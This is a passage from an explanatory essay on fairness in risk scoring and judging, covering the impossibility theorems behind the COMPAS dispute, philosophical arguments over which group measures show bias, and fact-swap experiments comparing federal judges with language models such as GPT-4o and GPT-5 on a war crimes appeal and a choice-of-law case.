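If 50 percent of Group 1 and 20 percent of Group 2 reoffend, and each group's average risk score equals its reoffending rate, then x + y = 1 for Group 1 and 4x + y = 1 for Group 2, where x is the average score of people who don't reoffend and y is the average score of those who do. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 0, so x and y can be the same in both groups only if the score predicts perfectly. If people who don't reoffend averaged 15 percent in both groups, reoffenders would have to average 85 percent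 in Group 1 and 40 percent in Group 2.

The proof also applies outside criminal justice and to estimates made without a computer. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a test for a disease that more women than men carry. Unless the test is perfect, at least one of three things must be true: its estimates are systematically too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher scores on average than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher scores on average than carriers of the other.

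Statistical parity requires a court to flag the same share of each group. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that this measure is incompatible with both equal error rates and calibration, which are also incompatible with each other. Chouldechova sets statistical parity aside because it is hard to justify when predicting reoffending, since the groups reoffend at different rates.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions hold even approximately, the case must be close to one of the two exceptions, equal base rates or perfect prediction. By their formula, if the conditions hold to within 1 percent, then either the base rates differ by at most about 10.5 percentage points, or people for whom the event occurs have an average score of at least 89.5 percent. If they hold to within 5 percent, the figures are about 32 points and 68 percent.

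The base rates in the COMPAS data differed by 12 points. With a gap of that size, the theorem rules out meeting the conditions to within 1 percent with any realistic score, but it leaves open whether a useful score could meet them to within 5 percent.

### Ways round the conflict, and their price

One response is to keep the score calibrated and equalise only one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* how to do this by making the score less informative for the group for which it is more accurate. The court picks some of that group's members at random and replaces their scores with the group's base rate.

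Suppose harmless people have an average score of 15 percent in Group 1 and 10 percent in Group 2. By the equation above, reoffenders average 85 percent in Group 1 and 60 percent in Group 2. If the court replaces the scores of a random half of Group 2 with 20 percent, harmless people in Group 2 also average 15 percent, and the scores stay calibrated. But reoffenders in Group 2 now average only 40 percent, so the gap between the two groups' reoffenders grows from 25 points to 45. The change helps nobody in Group 1, and the court ignores the facts of the case for a randomly chosen half of Group 2. Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method can do better if the scores were already as accurate as the data allow and must stay calibrated.

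Sometimes even this is impossible. If harmless people in Group 1 had an average score of 25 percent, the court could not raise the Group 2 average to match, because giving everyone in Group 2 the base rate would raise it only to 20 percent. Pleiss and colleagues found this problem with COMPAS. Matching the false positive measure for Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving them all their group's base rate.

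Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, explain why such repairs tend to move unfairness around. They add up the miscalibration between the groups and the two gaps in average scores, giving more weight to places where both groups are well represented. For any score that is calibrated across the whole population, the total is fixed:

total unfairness = mean squared error × (Group 1's share of people with the event − Group 1's share of people without it)

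In the example, Group 1 has 500 of the 700 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,300 non-reoffenders, so the term in brackets is 0.71 − 0.38 = 0.33. The coin tosses remove the gap between harmless people but raise the total, the mean squared error, from 0.0775 to 0.0975, or by about a quarter. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness methods to the COMPAS data, reducing one kind of unfairness also tended to increase another and raise the total.

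The formula also means that a more accurate score has less total unfairness to distribute, which is a good reason to improve predictions before arguing about how to adjust them. However, the total does not measure justice. A gap that hurts one group can cancel a gap that hurts the other, so a score with a small total could still treat both groups badly in different ways.

A different approach is to require calibrated scores but equal error rates only for the decisions based on them. The blog post *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* gives a small example. Two groups have 50 people each, and the predicted event happens to 40 people in Group 1 and 10 in Group 2. A test flags all of these people, plus a fifth of the others (2 in Group 1 and 8 in Group 2), so the error rates are equal. The scores are also calibrated if flagged people get 95 percent in Group 1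 (40 of 42) and 56 percent in Group 2 (10 of 18), and everyone else gets zero. A judge who detained everyone scoring above 50 percent would then have the same error rates for both groups.

The tradeoff is that detention is much less likely to be justified in Group 2, where 8 of the 18 people detained are harmless, compared with 2 of 42 in Group 1. The equality also depends on the cutoff. A judge who detained only people whose risk was above 60 percent would detain nobody in Group 2 and miss all its offenders.

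*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) shows when this approach is possible and how to find the most accurate scores it allows. Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the racial gaps in error rates at a cutoff of 54 percent and kept the scores calibrated. This is consistent with the result of Pleiss and colleagues, who tried to equalise average scores rather than decisions at one cutoff. The method needs sufficiently informative data, and it changes some people's scores at random. A version of it can cover a range of cutoffs with some loss of accuracy, but New York's bail judges released such different shares of defendants that one range might not suit a whole court.

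Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar used lending data to test a way of giving creditworthy people the same chance of a loan whatever their education. The most accurate model approved 79.5 percent of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1 percent of those with less. Adjusting the scores to equalize these rates brought both to 72.7 percent and raised the lender's losses by about 3 percent. Leaving sensitive facts out of the data instead was worse for both groups and for the lender, with approvals falling to 60.3 and 51.8 percent and losses rising by 14 percent.

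Courts could also accept small gaps. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV and error rates that the identity allows for two groups. Raising the permitted gap from zero to 10 points increased the number from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted gap of 5 points, many combinations were possible as long as the groups' base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

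The COMPAS base rates of 51 and 39 percent are within that range. Suppose a score had PPVs of 64 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white ones, and false negative rates of 55 and 50 percent. By the identity, the false positive rates would be 26 and 22 percent, so no gap would be larger than 5 points. The white figures are close to what COMPAS already achieved. The Black false positive rate would fall from 45 to 26 percent, which would spare many people who would not have reoffended, but the score would miss 55 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. A court might well accept that, but it would be choosing to release more people who go on to reoffend.

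Bell and colleagues also looked for such solutions in real data. In Ukrainian mathematics exams, where the base rates were 40 percent for rural students and 28 percent for urban ones, they found solutions for almost any number of students selected. In the German exam, with rates of 27 and 9 percent, they found none. The searches used people's actual outcomes, which were already known, so they show that a nearly fair selection can exist, but not that a court could find it in advance.

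People may also change their behaviour in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a rule can then have equal PPVs and equal error rates across groups, even if the groups start out in different circumstances. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can do this only if it leads both groups to offend at the same rate. To design such a rule, a court would need to know how each group responds to the threat of detention, which is much harder than adjusting a score.

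The conflict described so far concerns questions with two possible answers, such as whether someone will reoffend. It need not arise when the answer is an amount. Suppose the right award in a contract dispute could be anything from $0 to $100,000, and a system can detect only whether it is above or below $50,000, so it estimates either $75,000 or $25,000. Large companies bring 90 percent of the claims in the upper half and 10 percent of those in the lower half, but within each half, the size of the claim is unrelated to who brings it. The estimates are then calibrated for both kinds of claimant, and claims of equal merit get equal estimates, even though the estimates are imperfect and the average claim differs between the groups. An AI judge that sets damages may therefore be able to meet standards that a bail score cannot. Elzayn and Goldin, whose abstract example this adapts, also give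 conditions under which the conflict still arises.

### Human judges and the same arithmetic

These theorems apply to human decisions too, although people usually cite them in arguments about algorithms. The proofs use only the counts of right and wrong decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result is equally true of "a system of human decision-makers". A bail judge need not write down a score, but when she jails someone to prevent misconduct she is making a yes-or-no prediction, so Chouldechova's identity applies to her.

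The invented bail judge from the discussion of New York is an example of this conflict. She saw 100 white defendants, 30 of whom would have committed misconduct if released, and 100 Black defendants, 40 of whom would have. She jailed 19 white defendants, including 7 who would have behaved, and 29 Black defendants, including 9 who would have behaved.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 7/70 = 10% | 9/60 = 15% |
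| False negative rate | 18/30 = 60% | 20/40 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 12/19 = 63% | 20/29 = 69% |

The human judge is biased against Black defendants by ProPublica's measure, because she jails a larger share of the Black defendants who would have behaved than of the white defendants who would have. By Northpointe's measure, she is if anything biased against white defendants, because a larger share of the white people she jails would have behaved. The dispute over COMPAS therefore applies to her too. She could change which gaps remain, but she could not remove all of them as long as the base rates differ and she makes mistakes.

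An inconsistent judge may do well on one measure and badly on another. A court that decided by lottery would have no gap in error rates, but if 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other would reoffend, the same would be true of the people it jailed from each group. If inconsistency partly explains why New York's judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithms, it may also have widened the racial difference in how often detention was justified.

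Unequal false positive rates are therefore not enough to show that a machine is more biased than the judges it would replace. That comparison requires the same rates for the judges, which are hard to calculate because no one knows what the people they detained would have done if released. A company also cannot truthfully promise a bail score that is fair by every measure unless the groups have equal base rates or the score is never wrong. Philosophers disagree about which gaps are unjust, but a court that uses one score for every case has to choose which gaps to accept, either openly or by default. When many judges decide cases, each may be making a different choice without knowing it.

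## Choosing which group measure counts as evidence of bias

When a risk score does better than a judge on one measure and worse on another, its seller can call it less biased by citing only the first. To choose between measures, we need a reason to think that a gap between groups on a particular measure shows that someone treated one group worse. Philosophers and lawyers have offered reasons for both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Several agree that unequal error rates do not prove bias, but they disagree about how much evidence of it those rates provide.

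### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven measures proposed as requirements of fairness, including calibration and equal error rates. To test them, he imagines a prediction that seems clearly fair. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into Room A or Room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score, predicts heads if it is above 50 percent, and ignores the rooms.

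In Hedden's example, the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people with 75% coins (9 get heads) | 10 people with 60% coins (6 get heads) |
| Predicted tails | 8 people with 12.5% coins (1 gets heads) | 10 people with 40% coins (4 get heads) |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
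| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| All errors | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms because they are the coins' true chances. The other ten measures all differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are the same, with half the people in each room getting heads. The predictor makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are closer to 50 percent, which makes them harder to predict. Hedden concludes that none of the ten measures is a requirement of fairness. He thinks calibration probably is one, but that it is not enough by itself.

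*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò and two other colleagues. According to Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, they object that Hedden's predictor uses each coin's own chance, whereas a risk score for one person is based on how other people behaved. They think fairness measures apply only to the second kind of prediction. Fleisher responds by changing the example so that the coins come from factory runs, each with its own bias, and the labels record how earlier coins from the same run landed. The predictions are now based on other coins, but they are no less fair to either room, and the error rates still differ.

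The random sorting is a greater limitation. If thousands of people went into each room at random, the two rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins and error rates. A large gap between two large groups of defendants therefore almost certainly has a cause other than chance. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, affects how people behave and what their records contain, and that a gap may be some evidence of unfairness. His example shows only that the predictor need not be the cause of a gap.

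### One risk threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a court should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as it can and then treat equally risky people alike. The costs determine where to draw the line. Detaining someone whose risk is r prevents a crime with probability r, but always imposes the cost of detention, so it is worthwhile when:

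r > cost of detention / benefit of preventing a crime

If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the threshold is 50 percent. As long as the costs and benefits are the same for everyone, using a lower threshold for one group would give its members' freedom less weight.

Suppose a court applies the 50 percent threshold to two groups of 100 people, and its risk estimates are all correct.

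| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk, released | 0 people | 40 people (8 would reoffend) |
| 40% risk, released | 40 people (16 would reoffend) | 40 people (16 would reoffend) |
| 60% risk, detained | 60 people (36 would reoffend) | 20 people (12 would reoffend) |
| False positive rate | 24/48 = 50% | 8/64 = 12.5% |
| False negative rate | 16/52 = 31% | 24/36 = 67% |

The court applies the same rule to everyone, yet it detains harmless people in Group 1 four times as often as harmless people in Group 2. Researchers call this the problem of inframarginality. To see whether a court has a double standard, we need to look at marginal cases, meaning the riskiest people it releases and the least risky people it detains. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they change with the mix of risk levels in a group even when the standard stays the same.

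False positive rates can differ between groups by more than the base rates alone would suggest. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders is 1.9 times as high in Group 1, but the false positive rate is four times as high. COMPAS's false positive rates also differed by more than the base rates explained, but this excess is not by itself a sign of a double standard.

A double standard can even make the false positive rates equal. If the court also detained the 40 people in Group 2 with a 40 percent risk, both groups would have a rate of 50 percent. But the court would be detaining 24 more people in Group 2 who would not reoffend, while releasing equally risky people in Group 1, and nobody in Group 1 would be better off. The court could instead lower Group 1's rate to match Group 2's by releasing 45 of the 60 high-risk people in Group 1. It would then expect 27 of them to reoffend, and would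 still be detaining equally risky people in Group 2.

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar produce calibrated scores that give equal error rates at one cutoff, but even they acknowledge that equal rates generally require different decisions from those the most accurate scores would recommend.

The same score can also mean different levels of risk for different groups. COMPAS overstates women's risk. By Corbett-Davies and Goel's figures, a woman who scores seven is about as risky as a man who scores five, so a cutoff of seven for everyone would hold women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women to avoid this. Treating people equally can therefore require taking their group into account when scoring their risk.

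The case for one threshold is weaker when mistakes harm some people more than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention might do more harm to Black defendants, which could justify a higher threshold for them. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects more broadly that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect what the decision-maker wants, such as profit. He argues that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare. This objection matters in court because a judge who gives too little weight to the harm of losing a job or home can apply one threshold to everyone and still detain too many people.

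### Who was more at risk of a mistake

The court detained half of the harmless defendants in Group 1 but only an eighth of those in Group 2, so the harmless defendants in Group 1 still seem to have a complaint. Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that this complaint misdescribes the risk they faced.

He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 students deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80 percent of the Bs in each section are correct. She therefore wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A students in Section 1 (10 percent) and 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40 percent).

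Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 put him at greater risk. Long replies that the same teacher would have graded him the same way in Section 1, and a B would still have had a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Filbert can complain about his grade, but he has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, so he cannot complain that the teacher was unfair to Section 2.

Long then makes the teacher harsher on Section 1, where she now gives 12 Bs, 3 of them wrongly. The false positive rate in Section 1 is still only 15 percent, compared with 40 percent in Section 2. Yet Filbert should now prefer Section 2, so the teacher is treating Section 1 worse even though its false positive rate is lower.

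This argument works only if the teacher ignores which section a paper comes from. She could mark down borderline papers in Section 2 because that section is weaker on average, and still be right about 80 percent of her Bs in both sections. Filbert would then have a good reason to wish he had been in Section 1. Similarly, a risk score might be calibrated because it treats group membership as evidence of risk, and some defendants could truthfully say they would have gone free in another group.

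Calibration can even require judging people by their group. Hedden imagines that the coins have no labels, and we know only that coins in Room A land heads 10 percent of the time and those in Room B 30 percent. The only way to calibrate the scores is then to judge people by their room. If he had to choose, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration and give up the rule against considering groups. That choice is much harder when the group is a race.

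Long also considers a case where a high score brings a benefit, such as a cash payment. Because Black defendants had a higher base rate in Broward County, the court would have to set a higher threshold for them to equalize false positive rates, and would deny some of them money that it gave to equally risky white defendants. He thinks the measure seemed right for COMPAS only because the group with the higher base rate was also the disadvantaged one. He accepts that false positives can matter indirectly, for example if each mistaken detention does more damage in a community that already has many.

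### What to believe and how to treat people

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) gives more weight to error rates. She argues that measures such as positive predictive value concern what to believe about someone with a given score, but fairness is usually about how we treat people. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable if Bill sues him, but acquit him if he is charged with a crime. Her belief is the same in both cases, but a wrongful conviction is a much worse mistake than a wrongful award of damages. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as the jurist William Blackstone's ratio suggests, a juror should convict only when she is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, sure.

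Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45/28) and 0.5 for white ones (23/48). COMPAS seems to have given less weight to jailing a harmless person if that person was Black.

Hellman accepts that unequal ratios can mislead. The court with one threshold for Groups 1 and 2 has ratios of 1.6 and 0.2, although it weighs mistakes the same way for both. She treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness and says they create a duty to check two things.

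The data may be inaccurate, since arrests partly reflect where police patrol. Even accurate data may record an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that takes this into account may predict better, but it also keeps people in prison partly because someone wronged them. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Checking that the board applied the same risk threshold to every prisoner would not reveal this injustice, because the risk estimates could all be correct.

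Her distinction between belief and treatment is less sharp once a judge acts on the scores. In one of Long's examples, a score of 8 means an 80 percent risk for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black ones. A judge who does not know this and detains everyone with an 8 will wrongly detain 20 percent of the white defendants with that score and 40 percent of the Black ones, so the judge's false belief about the score leads to worse treatment of Black defendants.

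Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts calibration as a test of bias for a different reason. He argues that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and he sees no clear reason to treat algorithms differently. We may think this about hiring partly because nobody checks whether interviewers' ratings are calibrated. If records showed that women had to be better than men to get the same rating, many people would call that bias.

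### What calibration misses

A score can be calibrated and still fail one group badly. Suppose two groups each have 100 people, half with a 10 percent risk and half with a 50 percent risk. In Group 1, job history distinguishes the low-risk people from the high-risk people, and the score uses it. In Group 2, only family support distinguishes them, and the developers never collected that information, so everyone gets the average score of 30 percent. The court detains anyone who scores above 25 percent.

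| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 people at 10%, 50 at 50% | 100 people at 30% |
| People who would reoffend | 30 | 30 |
| People detained | 50 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 25/70 = 36% | 70/70 = 100% |

The scores are calibrated and the court uses one threshold, yet it detains 50 people in Group 2 whose real risk is only 10 percent. It would have released them if the developers had asked about their families. The false positive rates show this problem, and they are stronger evidence than usual because the two groups have the same mix of risks.

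Someone can also discriminate on purpose while keeping scores calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, an illegal practice in American banking. A bank that rates applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history, can have calibrated scores and still refuse loans to creditworthy people from minorities. A test for bias by one trait, such as race, may also miss bias by another, such as sex, as with COMPAS.

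*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes Spanning, a requirement weaker than calibration that is compatible with equal error rates in some nontrivial cases. But every calibrated score meets Spanning, so the score in the table would pass it.

Fleisher argues that calibration is not always necessary for fairness either. He imagines a city that gives every house the highest score for lead paint, because removing the paint is cheap and missing it could poison a child. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score goes with a higher risk for them than for others, but nobody has reason to object. This example is less convincing, since giving every house the same score is a decision to treat them all rather than an estimate of risk.

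### Using a gap as a signal

Since each measure has counterexamples, Fleisher suggests treating them all as evidence of unfairness or fairness rather than as definitions. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a fair system would be to produce it. When base rates differ between groups, we should expect even a fair judge to produce a gap in false positive rates, so the gap alone is weak evidence of unfairness. The same gap is much stronger evidence when the groups have similar risks.

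Fleisher considers the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates stronger evidence about bias than its calibration, because a fair justice system would have roughly equal rates. That may be right about the system as a whole, including the effects of policing and poverty. But the gap doesn't show that COMPAS was more biased than the judges.

American employment law has long used a warning signal of this kind, the four-fifths rule, which flags a hiring test if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. According to *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, violating the rule does not legally establish discrimination, and the rule is crude enough that it will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do.

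When a gap appears in a risk score, the court and the developers owe the people affected an explanation. They should check whether each score means the same risk in both groups, preferably using a label that depends less on policing, and whether judges applied the same threshold to both. They should also look for missing facts that would separate safe from dangerous people in the group with more mistakes. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proposes measuring how far a system's decisions differ from those that a single threshold would produce. If the court in the earlier example detained the extra 40 people in Group 2, 40 of its 200 decisions would differ. Researchers would have to estimate the true risks, so flawed data could make this measure miss the problem too.

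A human judge owes the same explanation but would find it harder to give. The invented New York judge's ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate was 0.17 for white defendants and 0.30 for Black defendants. She never wrote down her estimates of risk, so nobody can tell whether she overestimated the danger from Black defendants, used a lower threshold for them, or saw a different mix of people. If she recorded an estimate before each decision, researchers could begin to separate these explanations. A risk score already provides such a record, which is an advantage if the company lets outsiders examine it.

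Whatever the cause, adjusting the scores until the gap disappears may help nobody. COMPAS's developers could equalize false positive rates by raising white defendants' scores, but Black defendants would be no better off. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence of unfairness but not the unfairness itself. If the gap comes from a missing fact, the remedy is better data. If one group suffers more from detention, that group may need a higher threshold. If the groups' risks really differ because of earlier injustice, Hedden advises considering remedies outside the algorithm, such as criminal justice reform or a change in how courts act on the scores.

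## Changing facts that the law treats as irrelevant

A gap in outcomes between two groups of defendants is hard to interpret because their cases differ. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing only one fact in a case, one that the law treats as irrelevant. If judges convict a dentist more often than a landscaper on identical evidence, the occupation must have made the difference. The test doesn't require knowing the right verdict, so it works even where experienced lawyers would disagree about it.

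### Why the test needs two swaps

This kind of fact-swap test is easy to pass on its own. A judge who rejected every appeal unread would treat sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants alike. Researchers therefore also need to change a relevant fact, such as the precedent that covers the case, and check that the verdicts change.

A human judge who has decided one version of a case will remember it when reading the other, so researchers give the versions to different judges and compare the averages. This takes many judges, and it can miss biases that run in opposite directions. If half the judges are 10 percentage points more likely to convict the dentist and the other half are 10 points less likely, the averages will be equal. A language model that keeps no record of its earlier answers can decide both versions hundreds of times, but the results show only how that model behaves.

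The changed fact must also be irrelevant to the question. A defendant's occupation should not affect a burglary verdict, but it may matter a lot in a bribery case. Some improper influences, such as the skill of the advocates, are not facts of the case, so they need a different test.

### A war crimes appeal

In a study published in 2016, the law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real one at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically toward those crimes.

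Some judges received a precedent saying that this proof was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, while the others received one saying that it was necessary, which supported overturning the conviction. Each judge also read about one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat, a Croat, deeply regretted the violence and had become vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković, a Serb, had publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

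In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the case to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences and regression results in the paper.

| Defendant and precedent | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
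| Unsympathetic, precedent supports conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic, precedent supports overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic, precedent supports overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Across the two precedents combined, the judges upheld 93 percent of convictions when the defendant was unsympathetic and 56 percent when he was sympathetic. The students upheld 77 percent for each defendant, and GPT-4o upheld 84 percent for the unsympathetic defendant and 90 percent for the sympathetic one.

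Precedent had the opposite pattern of effects. The students upheld 92 percent of convictions when the precedent supported them and 60 percent when it did not, and GPT-4o upheld 98 and 76 percent. The judges upheld 65 percent when the precedent supported the conviction and 86 percent when it did not, though this difference could be chance.

Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was a formalist, like the students. Formalism means deciding by legal rules and precedent alone. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to justice, policy and their own psychology, and many think some of these influences improve the law.

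GPT-4o was less formalist than the label suggests, since it still upheld three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent required it to overturn. Posner and Saran suspect that it leans toward upholding because real appeal courts usually do. The absence of a sympathy effect is also uncertain. With 50 runs for each defendant, the 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which rules out anything like the judges' 37-point gap but not a bias of a few points against the unsympathetic defendant.

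The evidence about the judges is even weaker. There were only about eight in each condition, and most of the sympathy effect comes from the 40 percent in the first row. A few different votes there would have removed much of it. Posner and Saran add that the precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully reject them. They also note that remorse might be relevant if it is evidence of what the defendant intended, though none of the judges gave that as a reason. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so we can't tell whether the judges were influenced by the defendants' character or by prejudice against Serbs.

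None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, which read as ordinary legal argument. A fact-swap test can therefore reveal things that an appeal court would miss. Three judges voted to overturn the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. Posner and Saran found no such inconsistencies in GPT-4o's answers.

When Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 GPT-4o runs with the same settings, 24 verdicts changed. The trial judgment and precedents were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries it had written itself.

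### Changing the instructions or the model

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges. They told it that real judges often consider sympathy and that it should too. GPT-4o still showed no sympathy effect, but precedent no longer affected its decisions. They also told it to decide as a legal realist in the version of the case where it had always upheld the conviction. It upheld the conviction again and added some policy arguments.

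The defendant's character affected GPT-4o's answers only when Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. By their description, GPT-4o then became more likely to endorse the sympathetic defendant's conviction, which is the reverse of what the judges did, yet they treat the result as a step toward human behaviour. A fact-swap result therefore applies to a model with a particular set of instructions, and a court that rewrote the instructions would need to test the model again.

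Posner and Saran reran the case 14 times with different models and settings, and 12 of the reruns gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as did GPT-4.1 at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the unsympathetic defendant at one setting.

Posner and Saran suggest that newer models noticed the defendant's character because they read the full documents, whereas GPT-4o's summaries may have dropped those details. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their report that the details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o read in full.

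### An ordinary car accident

Few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment with a more routine case, which Daniel Klerman and Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. In that case, a woman was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving. A court valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

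The answer depended on where she sued. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived at the time. The experiment varied the court, the location of the accident and which side was more sympathetic. Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times with GPT-5.

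| Court and facts | Correct law | Judges who applied the cap | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | No cap | 1 of 8 | 0 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Kansas | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota, both lived in Nebraska | No cap | 9 of 25 | 0 of 50 |

GPT-5 chose the correct law every time, while the judges chose it in 32 of 61 cases, or 52 percent. Sympathy, the irrelevant fact, had no clear effect on GPT-5 or the judges, but the judges handled the relevant facts badly. In South Dakota, they applied the cap slightly less often when it was correct than when it was not.

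GPT-4.1's results show even more plainly why the second swap is necessary. The model always chose the state where both people lived, whichever court was hearing the case. Sympathy made no difference to its answers, but it was right exactly half the time. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50 percent. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, GPT-4o 90, o4-mini 79 and Llama 4 Maverick 75. None of these models showed a sympathy effect.

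The comparison between 100 and 52 percent probably exaggerates how often the judges misapplied the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, because it requires courts to weigh several connections, including the place of the injury. A judge who chose the law of the state where the accident happened may have weighed them differently without making a mistake. Under Wyoming's clear rule, the judges were right in 10 of 13 cases, or 77 percent.

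But many of the South Dakota rulings were mistaken on any view. In 14 of the 26 that departed from the expected answer, the judge thought the two people lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, and the applicable law depends on where people lived when it happened. Unlike in a real case, these judges had no clerks or colleagues to catch the error.

Some of the other departures may have been deliberate. The judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 percent. The sample is too small to show that they disliked the cap, but the two Wyoming judges who wrongly declined to apply it both relied on an exception for public policy.

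### Is sympathy bias or judgment?

Posner does not think that formalism makes GPT a better judge. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are formalists too, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Judge AI* makes the same argument more fully, reasoning that if professionals are better judges than students, and GPT decides like a student, then GPT is probably worse than the professionals.

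This does not follow. Experienced judges may be better than students at running a trial, recognising a lie or foreseeing the effects of a ruling, and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's character. The machine resembled the students in that one respect, and nobody has shown that ignoring character makes students worse judges.

A stronger defence of the judges is that rules sometimes lead to unjust results, and a good judge should notice when they do. Posner and Saran distinguish sympathy for one of the parties from a moral objection to the rule itself, such as the belief that victims deserve full compensation. A fact-swap test can help separate the two. A judge who thinks damages caps are unjust will resist applying one whether the victim is a paramedic or a drug dealer, while a judge moved by sympathy will resist only for the paramedic.

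The judges in the war crimes appeal were deciding what aiding and abetting requires, and the answer had to be the same for Horvat and Vuković. A judge who thought it unjust to convict a man whose help was not aimed at the crimes had equal reason to free either man. So if the judges did treat the two men differently, that was bias. If they had been choosing a sentence, and the law allowed them to consider remorse, treating the men differently could have been good judgment.

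This defence also shows that the test does not measure whether a rule is just. A machine that applied an unjust rule to everyone would pass, because its verdicts would not depend on who the parties were. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) examines cases where following the rules conflicts with doing justice. Its six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

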